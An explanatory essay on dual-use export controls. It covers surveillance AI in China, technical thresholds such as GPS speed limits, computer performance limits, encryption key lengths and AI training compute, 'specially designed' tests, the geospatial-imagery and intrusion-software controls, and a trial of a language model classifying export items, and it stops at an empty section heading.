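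The researchers measured output using the official register in which Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades. They used a machine-learning model to sort the products by customer. For instance, it classified a system for monitoring traffic in a "smart city" as a government product and a recognition system for shops as a commercial one.

Simply comparing firms with and without police contracts would mislead, because successful firms probably win more contracts. The economists therefore used a triple-differences design. It measures how a firm's output changed after its contract, removes changes that affected the whole industry at the time, and compares the result between the two kinds of contract. In simplified form, the model is:

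products released = firm's usual level + industry trend + effect of a contract + extra effect of a data-rich contract

The last term is the one of interest. The firm's usual level accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as better founders, and the effect of a contract accounts for what any police contract brings, such as money and prestige.

Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the model would otherwise predict, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20% of what firms had typically released before their contracts, but it is considerably uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. The difference was about 1.0 after one year and fell to 0.5 after eighteen months before reaching 1.9 after three years. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 extra government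 products.

The commercial increase is evidence of sharing because a police contract should otherwise take engineers' time away from commercial work. But the firm can use the same footage, or a model trained on it, for both. Software that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can, with some changes, follow a customer around a shop. It isn't clear from the study whether firms reuse the footage or the trained model. The difference matters for privacy, since a contract might require a firm to delete the footage but let it keep the model.

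Firms might also have learnt to manage large amounts of data, which would help their commercial work without any direct reuse. They did release more software for storing and transmitting data after data-rich contracts. To test how much this mattered, Beraja and colleagues controlled for how much such software each firm had made before its contract. The estimate barely changed, which suggests that direct reuse was important.

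### What else could explain the result

Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than firms with other contracts, averaging about $35 million against $20 million. Permanent differences like these cannot explain the result, because the model compares each firm with itself over time. Faster growth among the firms with data-rich contracts could explain it, but the two groups had similar trends before their contracts. The estimate also held when the economists accounted for each firm's age, funding and earlier output.

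Areas with many cameras may be richer and have more commercial customers, so the economists controlled for local income, the value of the contract and the work it required. To check for political connections, they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai and, in another test, all contracts in a firm's home province. Because a prestigious police customer might also attract private buyers, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary. The result held in every check, but the checks can't rule out every local difference associated with having many cameras.

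The measurements are less secure. Nobody observed a firm training a commercial product on police video, and the number of cameras in an area is only a rough guide to how much video a firm received. The model that sorted products by customer was right in about 72% of test cases. Government products increased even more than commercial ones, so misclassified government products could account for some of the apparent commercial growth. The economists tried to prevent this by putting unclear products in a separate category, and the result held when they set a higher confidence threshold for the model's classifications. A count of products is also a poor measure of their quality or sales. The study is good evidence that police work helped commercial development in this industry, but weaker evidence that the effect was as large as the estimated two products.

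### Civilian suppliers and military AI

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Traditional defence suppliers led, but CSET reports that newer vendors and research institutions also appear to play an important part. According to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and vendors from outside the traditional defence sector won 764 contracts.

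These figures measure who supplies the army, which is only indirect evidence of shared software, because a company with civilian customers can write a military program from scratch and a state arms maker can build one from free civilian components. However, The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that some reuse is official policy, with subsidies and tax incentives encouraging civilian technology firms to adapt their products for military use, often on short schedules.

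Counting contracts also misses exchanges that involve no purchase. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026), a study of Estonian research funding, draws on work by Riebe and colleagues to list shared methods, staff, infrastructure and evaluation practices as routes between civilian and defence AI research. An engineer who changes jobs can take a training method from a shopping app to a targeting system without the transfer appearing in any patent or procurement notice.

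## Tests based on technical thresholds

The most direct way to separate risky items from ordinary ones is to measure them. Officials pick a feature that tends to rise with military value, such as a computer's speed, and set a threshold. Items above the threshold need a licence, and items below it usually do not. The test does not depend on what the maker intended or what the buyer plans, so it seems well suited to products that both soldiers and civilians use.

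Export control lists did not always contain numerical thresholds. CoCom's 1954 entry for computers, which Evans reproduces, was a single line covering every electronic computer except office calculating machines. By 1976 the entry filled three two-column pages. Western European governments wanted more trade with the East than the United States did, and the members often compromised by narrowing an entry to machines with particular properties.

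Regulators like thresholds because people with opposing interests can agree on a measurement. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018) lists criteria for choosing dual-use items, including whether members can specify an item clearly and objectively. The drafting guidelines that Evans reprints advise against entries that treat the same item differently according to its use. A manufacturer can check a threshold before designing a product, and officials in two countries should classify the product the same way.

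A threshold works well only if the feature tracks military value and if civilian and military products fall, and stay, on different sides of the number. The number may result more from bargaining than from engineering. When Wassenaar members negotiated over thermal cameras in 2004, the United States wanted to exempt from controls only cameras that took no more than 5 pictures a second, because its defence officials did not want an opponent to be able to watch someone throwing a grenade. Others wanted 30, the normal rate for video. A British industry adviser needed at least 8, the rate of some existing commercial cameras, and the members settled on 9.

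### Satellite-navigation receivers

The speed threshold for satellite-navigation receivers has lasted. The *Technical Annex* (2024) of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that restrict missile exports, controls receivers designed or modified for airborne use that can provide navigation information at more than 600 metres per second. US law uses the same figure (Kim, *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, 2022). Ordinary commercial GPS receivers come under a different, less restrictive entry.

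Many descriptions of the limit also give an altitude. This comes from an older version of the US Munitions List, which still appears in Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV*. That version covered only receivers designed to work both above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) or more. The current MTCR entry and the US dual-use entry based on it have no altitude limit.

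The figure of 600 metres per second works because few civilian products come near it. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second. A rocket with a range of 300 kilometres, the range at which the MTCR starts to list complete rockets, has to reach a much higher speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the minimum is the square root of gravity times range:

√(9.81 × 300,000) ≈ 1,700 metres per second

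Neither speed has changed much in decades, so the limit is still almost as useful as when it was set. But it does not address slower weapons. Most cruise missiles and nearly all small attack drones fly far below 600 metres per second, so an ordinary receiver can guide them. The MTCR list tries to fill this gap by also covering receivers designed or modified for the larger missiles and unmanned aircraft, but that criterion depends on the receiver's purpose rather than a measurement.

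The limit is also easier to evade than it looks, because a receiver calculates its speed in software. A manufacturer can comply by programming the receiver to stop reporting above 600 metres per second, but anyone able to change the program can remove that instruction. The MTCR list sets no numerical threshold for software that combines readings from several navigation sensors. It covers such software if it was designed or modified for certain navigation systems. According to a note in the list, this software commonly uses Kalman filtering, a method used in both missiles and phones.

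### Computer performance

Computers have no gap like the one between airliners and rockets. In 1991 CoCom adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance, which reduced a machine's processors, memory arrangement and arithmetic to one figure in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The computer designer Gordon Bell, quoted by Evans, complained at the time that the figure bore no relationship to a computer's performance on any program. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, likewise warned in its report *Export Controls* that MTOPS indicated raw speed and not how well a machine would perform a given task.

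From January 1996, the United States sorted countries into four tiers, according to GAO. Tier 1 included most US allies, and tier 4 consisted of states under a virtual embargo, according to the Arms Control Association. Most of the argument was over tier 3, which included Russia, China and India. The limits below come from Evans, GAO, HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) and the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as BIS was then called.

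| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12.5 | CoCom's list |
| September 1993 | 194 | US exports |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Most US exports |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Countries such as Russia and China |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Countries such as Russia and China |

Consumer machines reached the lower limits in 1999. Apple's 450-megahertz Power Mac G4 had a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy*, a civilian buyer in tier 3 could have a computer of up to 12,300 MTOPS without an individual licence, although the exporter had to notify the government first. The G4 did exceed the limit for military buyers, which was 2,000 MTOPS until it rose to 6,500 in early 2000. The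 rule was therefore milder than the flat ban on sales to the listed countries described in Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was 7,000 MTOPS until August 1999. Successive increases then raised it twelvefold in less than eighteen months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) described the last of these as the President's sixth revision and attributed it to rapid technological advances.

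A computer does not become less useful to a weapons designer because shops start selling better ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) criticised the government for not explaining which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the government's case for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS focused on how widely available such machines were. The limit had become an estimate of what the market sold. A computer that needed no licence in 2001 could be 6,800 times as fast as one that needed a licence in 1991. Evans points out that the United States built its first atomic bomb without any computer.

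The availability argument was still serious, because a control that buyers can easily avoid mostly hurts the sellers who obey it. When the United States delayed the sale of a Cray supercomputer to India, India built its own. Buyers could also assemble a fast machine from slow ones. In 1994 two engineers responding to a NASA request linked 16 ordinary desktop computers into one system, and others soon built much larger clusters. Simply added together, the ratings of 69 Power Macs would have exceeded even the January 2002 limit.

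Wassenaar members dropped the MTOPS measure in 2005, and the United States followed with the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Evans reports that the new measure, adjusted peak performance, had the more modest purpose of stopping only the most blatant attempts to buy a supercomputer.

### How fast a limit ages

The life of a performance limit depends on how far above ordinary products it starts and how fast those products improve. If the limit is *k* times ordinary performance, and performance doubles every *d* years, ordinary products reach it after:

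time = *d* × log₂(*k*)

If a limit is set at ten times ordinary performance and performance doubles every 18 months, ordinary performance reaches the limit in 1.5 × 3.32 years, or about five years. Evans notes that a change to the Wassenaar lists can take two years or more from proposal to adoption. Ordinary performance grows by a factor of 2.5 in two years, so a limit proposed at ten times the ordinary level is only four times the ordinary level by the time it takes effect, and ordinary performance reaches it three years later.

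A higher starting limit lasts longer, but not proportionally. A limit set at a hundred times ordinary performance lasts ten years, only twice as long as one set at ten times, and it leaves very powerful machines uncontrolled for most of that period. Officials can instead revise the limit often, but then they have to guess where the market will be when each revision takes effect. Evans found that predicting the next figure in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) had become something of a game among the delegations.

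### Encryption keys

Limits on encryption covered software directly. An encryption program scrambles a message using a key, and an attacker without the key can try every possible one. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tests a billion keys per second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and 2.3 years to try every 56-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key would take it far longer than the age of the universe.

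In 1992 the United States made it fairly easy to export mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered a weaker version of its web browser abroad than at home. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version in about eight days, using idle computers at research institutes. At the end of 1996 the government raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to give the authorities a way to recover keys, and it dropped that condition two years later. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

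In January 2000, the United States began allowing companies to export retail encryption products of any key length to most countries after a technical review. The Wassenaar members had exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from export controls in 1998. They removed the 64-bit limit in 2000 but kept the 56-bit threshold for other products.

Key length was a poor guide to military value because a bank needs as strong a key as an army does. The limit was a better guide to which messages an intelligence agency could hope to read, but anyone else with enough computers could read them too. Unlike an outdated computer limit, which inconveniences exporters, an outdated key limit therefore leaves customers exposed to criminals. The limit was also hard to defend technically, since a programmer with the source code can often lengthen a key with a small change.

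### Training compute and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides restricting advanced chips, the rule required licences to export the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers had not published the weights) if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

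A common rule of thumb estimates this total, known as training compute, for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model trains on tokens, which are pieces of text, often short words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weights. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly over the limit, so it would have needed a licence. Training one with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the limit.

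The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO. Shortly before that date, the new administration abandoned the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it. The bureau justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

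The AI Diffusion Rule nevertheless stayed on the books for another year and a half. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about another subject. That document confirms that BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no record of how the 10²⁶ limit would have worked in practice.

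The limit on training compute would probably not have worked for long. Training methods improve, so developers can reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take a tenth of that a little over three years later. The limit would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch, a problem that limits on computer speed do not have. Like a limit on computer speed, it would also catch too much over time, because cheaper chips would push a growing number of ordinary models over it.

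Developers can also pass abilities from a large model to a small one by training the small model on the large one's output, a method called distillation. If a model with a trillion weights generates a trillion tokens of training text, at about two operations per weight for each token, it uses about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a model with 20 billion weights on that text adds 1.2 × 10²³, which brings the total to about 2% of the limit. The small model will usually be weaker overall than the large one, but it may be nearly as good at the tasks the text covers.

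Fine-tuning causes a similar problem because it adds little compute but can greatly change what a model is good at. A company could take a general model below the limit and train it further on intelligence reports without getting much closer to 10²⁶ operations.

Some of the models with the clearest military uses are tiny. Training a detector to find vehicles in thermal images might involve 100,000 pictures, 300 passes through them and 300 billion operations per picture on each pass. The total is about 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the limit. Unlike the largest language models, such a model can run on a drone's own computer.

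Training compute is also harder to verify than the features in older thresholds. An inspector can test a receiver or a computer, but can't tell from a file of weights how many operations were used to train the model. Officials would have had to rely on the developer's records.

Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why US agencies have imposed so few. Cremean does not rule out future controls, since the technology may change enough to justify them, but wants any such controls to be narrow.

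### When a rough filter is good enough

Defenders of thresholds might reply that an imperfect filter can still be useful. Officials can't examine every computer or model, and a threshold helps them decide which to examine first. Evans concedes that even after clusters became common, the computer limits kept buyers from ordering a complete supercomputer, and that collecting and connecting the parts took time and skill.

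Technical thresholds work best when the danger requires a high value of the measured feature. Long-range rockets have to fly fast, so a speed threshold for satellite navigation receivers misses few of them. A threshold on training computation also works for AI if the concern is the most capable general models at a particular time. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ of them, so finishing in three months would take about 32,000 such chips. Few organisations have that many, and officials could question all of them.

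Where officials set a threshold also depends on what happens to items above it. If a developer only has to answer questions or test a model, a false alarm does little harm and officials can set the threshold low. If a developer has to wait months for a licence, as some computer exporters did, each false alarm may lose a sale or encourage a foreign competitor, and the pressure to raise the threshold grows.

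A technical threshold fails when most of the dangerous items are below it. A vehicle detector would fall under a limit of 10²⁶ operations and go unexamined, as would a version of the same model that finds lost hikers. A limit low enough to catch the vehicle detector would also catch the hiker-finding version and a large share of the world's image-recognition software.

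## Tests based on what software was designed for

A detector that finds vehicles and one that finds lost hikers can be the same size and take the same computing power to train, but they were built for different purposes. Many entries on control lists therefore depend on purpose. They cover software that is "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item, and technology that is "required" for those activities. To apply these tests, an exporter or official has to look at how the software was developed as well as what it can do.

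### When software counts as "specially designed"

Most countries have no definition of "specially designed", according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, an analysis by a British campaign group. The United States has had a detailed one since October 2013. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), officials describe it as "catch-and-release", because it first catches a wide range of items and then releases some of them. The definition in the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works roughly like this for software:

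1. The exporter checks whether the control-list entry uses the words "specially designed". If it doesn't, the test does not apply.
2. The definition catches the software if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. It also catches software for use in or with a listed item.
3. The exporter checks whether any of the releases applies. One is enough.

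One release is only for screws, washers and similar small parts. The other five can apply to software, and several refer to "ordinary" items, meaning items that are on no list or that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons:

- Officials have already ruled that the software is not specially designed.
- The software does the same job in the same way as software used with an ordinary product that is already in production.
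- The developer knew while writing it that it would work with both listed and ordinary items.
- The developer wrote it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
- The developer wrote it only for ordinary items.

The last three releases depend on what the developer knew, so the exporter can use them only with documents from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or patent declarations.

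BIS illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage-door opener. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so somebody could use it to set off a charge. But it has a short range and simple coding, and none of its features are specific to detonators. A transmitter with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the test.

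The releases can produce odd results for software. Suppose one company writes a navigation program only for a listed military drone. A second company writes identical code but plans from the start to sell it also to makers of ordinary drones that photograph crops. The test catches both programs. The second company can claim a release if its documents show both markets, while the first can't. Once crop drones with the second company's program are in production, the first company may be able to claim a release too, because its program does the same job as one in an ordinary product. BIS says that this release applies "regardless of the original design intent". The US test therefore depends on who else uses the same software as well as on why it was written.

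### When technology is "required"

The test for technology is narrower and covers only the information that is peculiarly responsible for a product reaching the controlled level or function. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach only 399 megahertz with production methods A, B and C, but can reach 400 or above by adding methods D and E. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five. They still count as "required" if they also help to make other products.

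Some control-list entries set no numerical threshold. One covers military aircraft and describes them only as specially designed "for military use". Under such an entry, any technology peculiar to making the aircraft military counts as "required", however minor it is. The exporter then has to decide what is peculiar to military use, a judgment that a numerical threshold would have avoided.

### Why these tests suit a missile part better than an algorithm

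A steering fin made for one missile has a shape and mounting that fit that missile. Its drawings probably name the missile, and an engineer can explain which properties of the fin let the missile turn as it does. To sell the fin for another purpose, the manufacturer will usually have to change it.

The Kalman filter, which missiles and phones both use to combine uncertain measurements, has no such connection to one product. Suppose a guidance system needs a licence if it is accurate to within 10 metres. The filter achieves 40 metres with cheap sensors and 5 with better ones. By the logic of the 400-megahertz example, the know-how behind the better sensors counts as required, but the filter does not because it is in both systems, even though neither would work without it. The test is based on what makes the difference between a controlled product and an uncontrolled one, and a general algorithm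 seldom does.

That is a sensible result for the filter itself, since a control on it would cover every phone. Modified software is harder to judge. For physical parts, BIS gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft. If the manufacturer alters the pump only to fit a military aircraft, the pump can still be released, but not if its performance also changes. For software, the US rules define "form" as the design, logic flow and algorithms, and "fit" as the ability to connect with other items. Changing only how a program connects to a military radio is therefore something like a change of fit.

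A neural network that a developer retrains to recognise tanks instead of cattle is a less clear case. Its design and algorithms may be the same as before, with only its weights changed, and the definition of form does not mention weights. An official could still argue that the network now has a different function, which is probably the better reading, but that argument would be about what the model does rather than its design.

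### Looking for purpose at each stage of building a model

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI proposes applying both tests to AI by looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. The vehicle detector shows how this might work.

The first stage is the basic learning algorithm, which is usually too general to be "required" or to reveal a purpose.

Training data are better evidence of what a model was designed for. Raw aerial photographs could be useful to a farmer or an artillery unit, but to train a detector, someone has to select, label and often alter them, and these choices increasingly reflect the model's purpose. A data set whose labels distinguish tanks from rocket launchers has few civilian uses, while an official can conclude much less from one labeled only "truck" and "car".

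By the time a model is trained, its developer has decided which categories it should distinguish, and its weights suit that task. An official can ask whether the model specifically enables a listed item to reach the performance or function that the entry describes. The last stage is integration, when a developer builds the model into a larger system. A detector that sends its results to a weapon's aiming system has a clearer purpose than the same detector on its own. Brockmann would also consider whether integration gives the system capabilities with a high potential for misuse, such as violations of human rights or the laws of war.

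The approach works best for specialised models, such as those that arms producers train on their own data. Brockmann admits that it works less well for off-the-shelf models and data sets that developers intend for many uses. These can still end up in military and security systems, but controlling all transfers of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The approach is meant to supplement the usual assessment of an item, not replace it.

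These tests are also weak because the purpose of software becomes clearest in the last stages of development, which the buyer can often carry out. A company can export a general image model that passes every check, and an army can then retrain it on its own labeled pictures of tanks. The military purpose becomes visible only after the export, and the developer could have learned of it earlier only from the customer.

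Brockmann suggests that governments publish guidance on how they read "required" and "specially designed or modified". Brockmann also suggests listing particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition systems, with technical parameters that make models and data easier to classify. The United States had already tried something similar for image analysis.

### The 2020 control on analysing satellite and aerial images

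On 6 January 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to export certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite and aerial pictures, to every country except Canada. The only licence exception was for some exports by or to the US government. The bureau's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed the software in a temporary category for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it has foreign policy reasons to control.

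The entry combined purpose with technical features. The software had to be specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to automate the analysis of such imagery or of point clouds, which are sets of measured points that describe a surface. It also had to do all of the following:

1. provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create examples of what the network should and should not find
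2. adjust the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation
3. train the network on the examples
4. use the trained network to find objects in imagery by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples

Because the criteria were cumulative, a product that lacked any one of them was outside the entry. Several products with much the same military value would have escaped:

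| Product | Why the entry does not cover it |
|---|---|
| A program that the user runs by typing commands | It has no graphical interface |
| A program that learns from examples at many angles instead of turning them all the same way | It does not adjust for rotation |
| A finished vehicle detector, sold without the tools that trained it | It does not train a network |
| A program that trains a different type of network, such as a transformer | The network is not convolutional |
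| A general machine-learning library | Its developers did not design it specially for geospatial imagery |

The entry's most striking omission is the finished detector, since an army that only wants to find vehicles may not need to train anything. A developer could also have removed a feature from a covered product, such as its graphical interface, so that the entry no longer covered it. An expert user would lose little by typing commands instead.

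The entry could also catch harmless products. A tool that helped an insurer count houses would have needed a licence even for a sale to Britain if it met all four criteria. Braverman and Wong (2020) write in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* that the entry also covered some software used for autonomous vehicles. The criteria described how one kind of product worked, which was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. But if BIS had covered all software that trains a network to find things in aerial pictures, the entry would also have caught crop monitoring, map-making and a good deal of university research.

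The control was in a temporary category that expires after one year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the same control to its international partners. The United States submitted a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS used both extensions, so the control lasted until 6 January 2023.

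The control appears to have lapsed in January 2023 without any other country adopting it through Wassenaar. The table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gives that month as the date when the software becomes EAR99, the label for items that match no entry. Any further extension would have needed a decision by the head of BIS and a published notice, but a June 2026 copy of the table lists no amendment after January 2022. The software is still in the table, but so is an epoxy resin whose date passed in 2016, so being listed does not show that a control is still in force.

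### The 2013 control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls related to intrusion software, after reports that Western companies had supplied spyware to repressive governments. France and the United Kingdom had proposed the new controls on surveillance products. The definition of intrusion software covers software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract data, change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

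The members controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In a spyware product, this roughly means that the control covers the operator's system and not the program on the victim's phone. Privacy International explains that the members left out the harmful programs because controlling them would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples. However, the members also controlled technology for developing intrusion software, which did cover knowledge about the programs themselves.

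According to a post on Just Security, people involved in the negotiations said they wanted to restrict large commercial surveillance products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police, but not tools that security researchers use legitimately. The post accepted this account of the intention but doubted that the text achieved it. It asked whether a security auditor's test program differs from the tool that delivers it, and when a line of code is "specially designed" to install intrusion software rather than other software.

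The problem was most serious for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to find weak points in its systems by trying to break in. A realistic test has to get past the same protections as a real attack, so the testers' tools may be designed to do the same things as an attacker's. The test is legitimate because the systems' owner consents to it, and that consent is not a property of the software.

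Defenders of the control thought critics were overlooking the word "specially". Privacy International argued that a tool would need a licence only if its designer intended it to develop, deliver or command intrusion software. On this reading, being useful for that purpose was not enough, so reports of security flaws would still not need a licence. Access Now, a digital rights group, compared the new controls with technical documents for existing products and found the controls "narrowly-tailored" to technologies with no purpose other than surveillance.

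The defenders' argument is persuasive for general software tools, but less so for penetration testing. Privacy International itself called the effect on commercial testing products one of the big outstanding concerns, although free and published tools were exempt. Its reassurances also relied on officials' stated intentions and on the hope that they would not want needless work, but a researcher who might face a penalty has to go by the text.

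### From the 2015 proposal to the 2021 US rule

The European Union applied the new controls from the end of 2014. The United States has committed to controlling everything on the Wassenaar lists (Federal Register, 2015), but it does not adopt changes to them automatically. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the US proposal in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments (BIS, 2022).

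Many of the objections were about delay. *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) describes some of the situations that commenters put to BIS. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a foreign company's product might have to wait for a licence before warning the company. The victim of an attack might need a licence before giving an infected device to a foreign specialist. Other commenters feared that the rule would cover general programming tools and antivirus programs that update themselves. BIS published 32 answers to common questions, but these provoked more objections.

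In a letter of March 2016, the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry groups that the United States would not implement the controls on intrusion software and would ask the other Wassenaar members to delete them. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, dates the retreat to 2015, but the letter suggests that the final decision came later. The other members did not agree to a deletion. In December 2017 they accepted three narrower changes, which the text of the 2021 US rule on govinfo, the US government's publications site, describes:

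- The control on hardware and software now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, to aim it more specifically at tools for malicious use.
- The control on technology no longer covers information that people exchange to report or analyse a security flaw so that somebody can fix it, or to respond to a cyber incident.
- A note excludes software that only provides updates authorised by the owner or operator of the system.

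The second change addressed the objection about warning a foreign company, but it abandoned the design test to do so. The same technical description of a flaw can be exempt when a researcher sends it to the people who will fix it and controlled when the researcher sells it to a spyware company.

The United States still left the controls out when it updated its list in October 2018, and adopted them only in 2021. Its rule added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, meant to avoid hindering legitimate research and incident response, according to the law firm WSGR. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the rule restricts exports for malicious activities and to certain countries and governments, but broadly permits legitimate security work. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a tool that falls under the rule because of its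 design therefore depends largely on the recipient and the purpose.

The compromise was workable but complicated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published another set of answers to more than 30 questions, and still had to address whether all penetration-testing products would fit the definition of intrusion software (BIS, 2022). The European Union started earlier, so its experience might have shown whether the original wording harmed security research, but Korzak notes that nobody has systematically collected data on licence applications, approvals and refusals. Both sides' predictions therefore remain largely untested.

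### Who decides

The exporter normally applies these tests first. In the United States, a company may have to work through "specially designed" as many as three times for one product: once under the rules for weapons, once for military items that BIS controls, and once for the rest of the dual-use list. The company also holds most of the evidence. Because the documents must date from the time of development, it is hard to invent a civilian purpose afterwards, and BIS considers them "in their totality", so a single brochure may not be enough. But a company that knows the rules can include civilian customers in its plans from the start, while a small developer who wrote a general program without keeping such records may be unable to prove that it was designed for general use.

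An exporter who is unsure can ask for a ruling. BIS can declare that a component or program is not specially designed if the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all agree. Britain offers a similar service, in which officials consider the product's original design purpose.

Two countries can reach different rulings on the same program. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics complained that the EU has no standard definition of "specially designed" and leaves the definition to each member state's agency, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022). Brockmann also finds that states interpret the phrase differently, which makes controls stricter in some states than in others.

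Even a detailed definition leaves doubts. The US introduced a control on software specially designed for developing chips with an advanced type of transistor. In their comments, the chip companies asked BIS to confirm that the control would not cover certain chip-design software. A design program that handles both old and new transistors is useful for developing the controlled chips, but it is difficult to say whether its makers designed it specially for that purpose.

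### A trial of language models

Classification takes skilled staff a lot of time, so the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, tried giving the task to a language model. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes how researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 example questions and a tool for looking up US federal regulations. They examined the answers for patterns but did not calculate an accuracy score.

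The model found the relevant rules and combined the control list with the separate section of definitions. It converted units correctly and identified an item from a physical description of its components. It also recognised an Nvidia AI circuit board from a picture alone. It correctly classified a chip-making machine from its name, even though a researcher had mistyped the model number.

IAPS calls these results promising but preliminary. The descriptions were short, and some contained hints. For example, one of the model's answers stated that the figures in the question matched the thresholds in a particular entry. Real applications include data sheets, letters about the intended use and much irrelevant material. IAPS wants BIS to run a pilot programme with realistic documents and unusual items, since officials already know how to classify the common ones.

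Accuracy matters more here than in many office tasks because, according to IAPS, checking a classification takes as much work as making one. If an official has to check every answer, the model saves no labour. IAPS therefore says a model must be at least as reliable as a human licensing officer. It also says the acceptable number of errors is zero, which is a stricter standard if officers ever make mistakes. A pilot would need to measure the officers' error rate as well as the model's.

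The two products that IAPS names are hardware, which a model can recognise from a picture or a product name. Software that may be "specially designed" would be a harder test. The model would need the contracts and marketing plans from the time of development to judge whether the program was written for general use or for a listed item. If those documents are missing or misleading, a better model would not solve the problem.

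## The exemption for published software and open models

An exporter who shows that software is already public can often avoid the question of what it was designed for. Most export control regimes exempt programs that anyone can obtain, along with much scientific research. This exemption covers open-source software, whose developers publish the source code for others to use and modify, and can also cover AI models with open weights.

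### What the rules exempt

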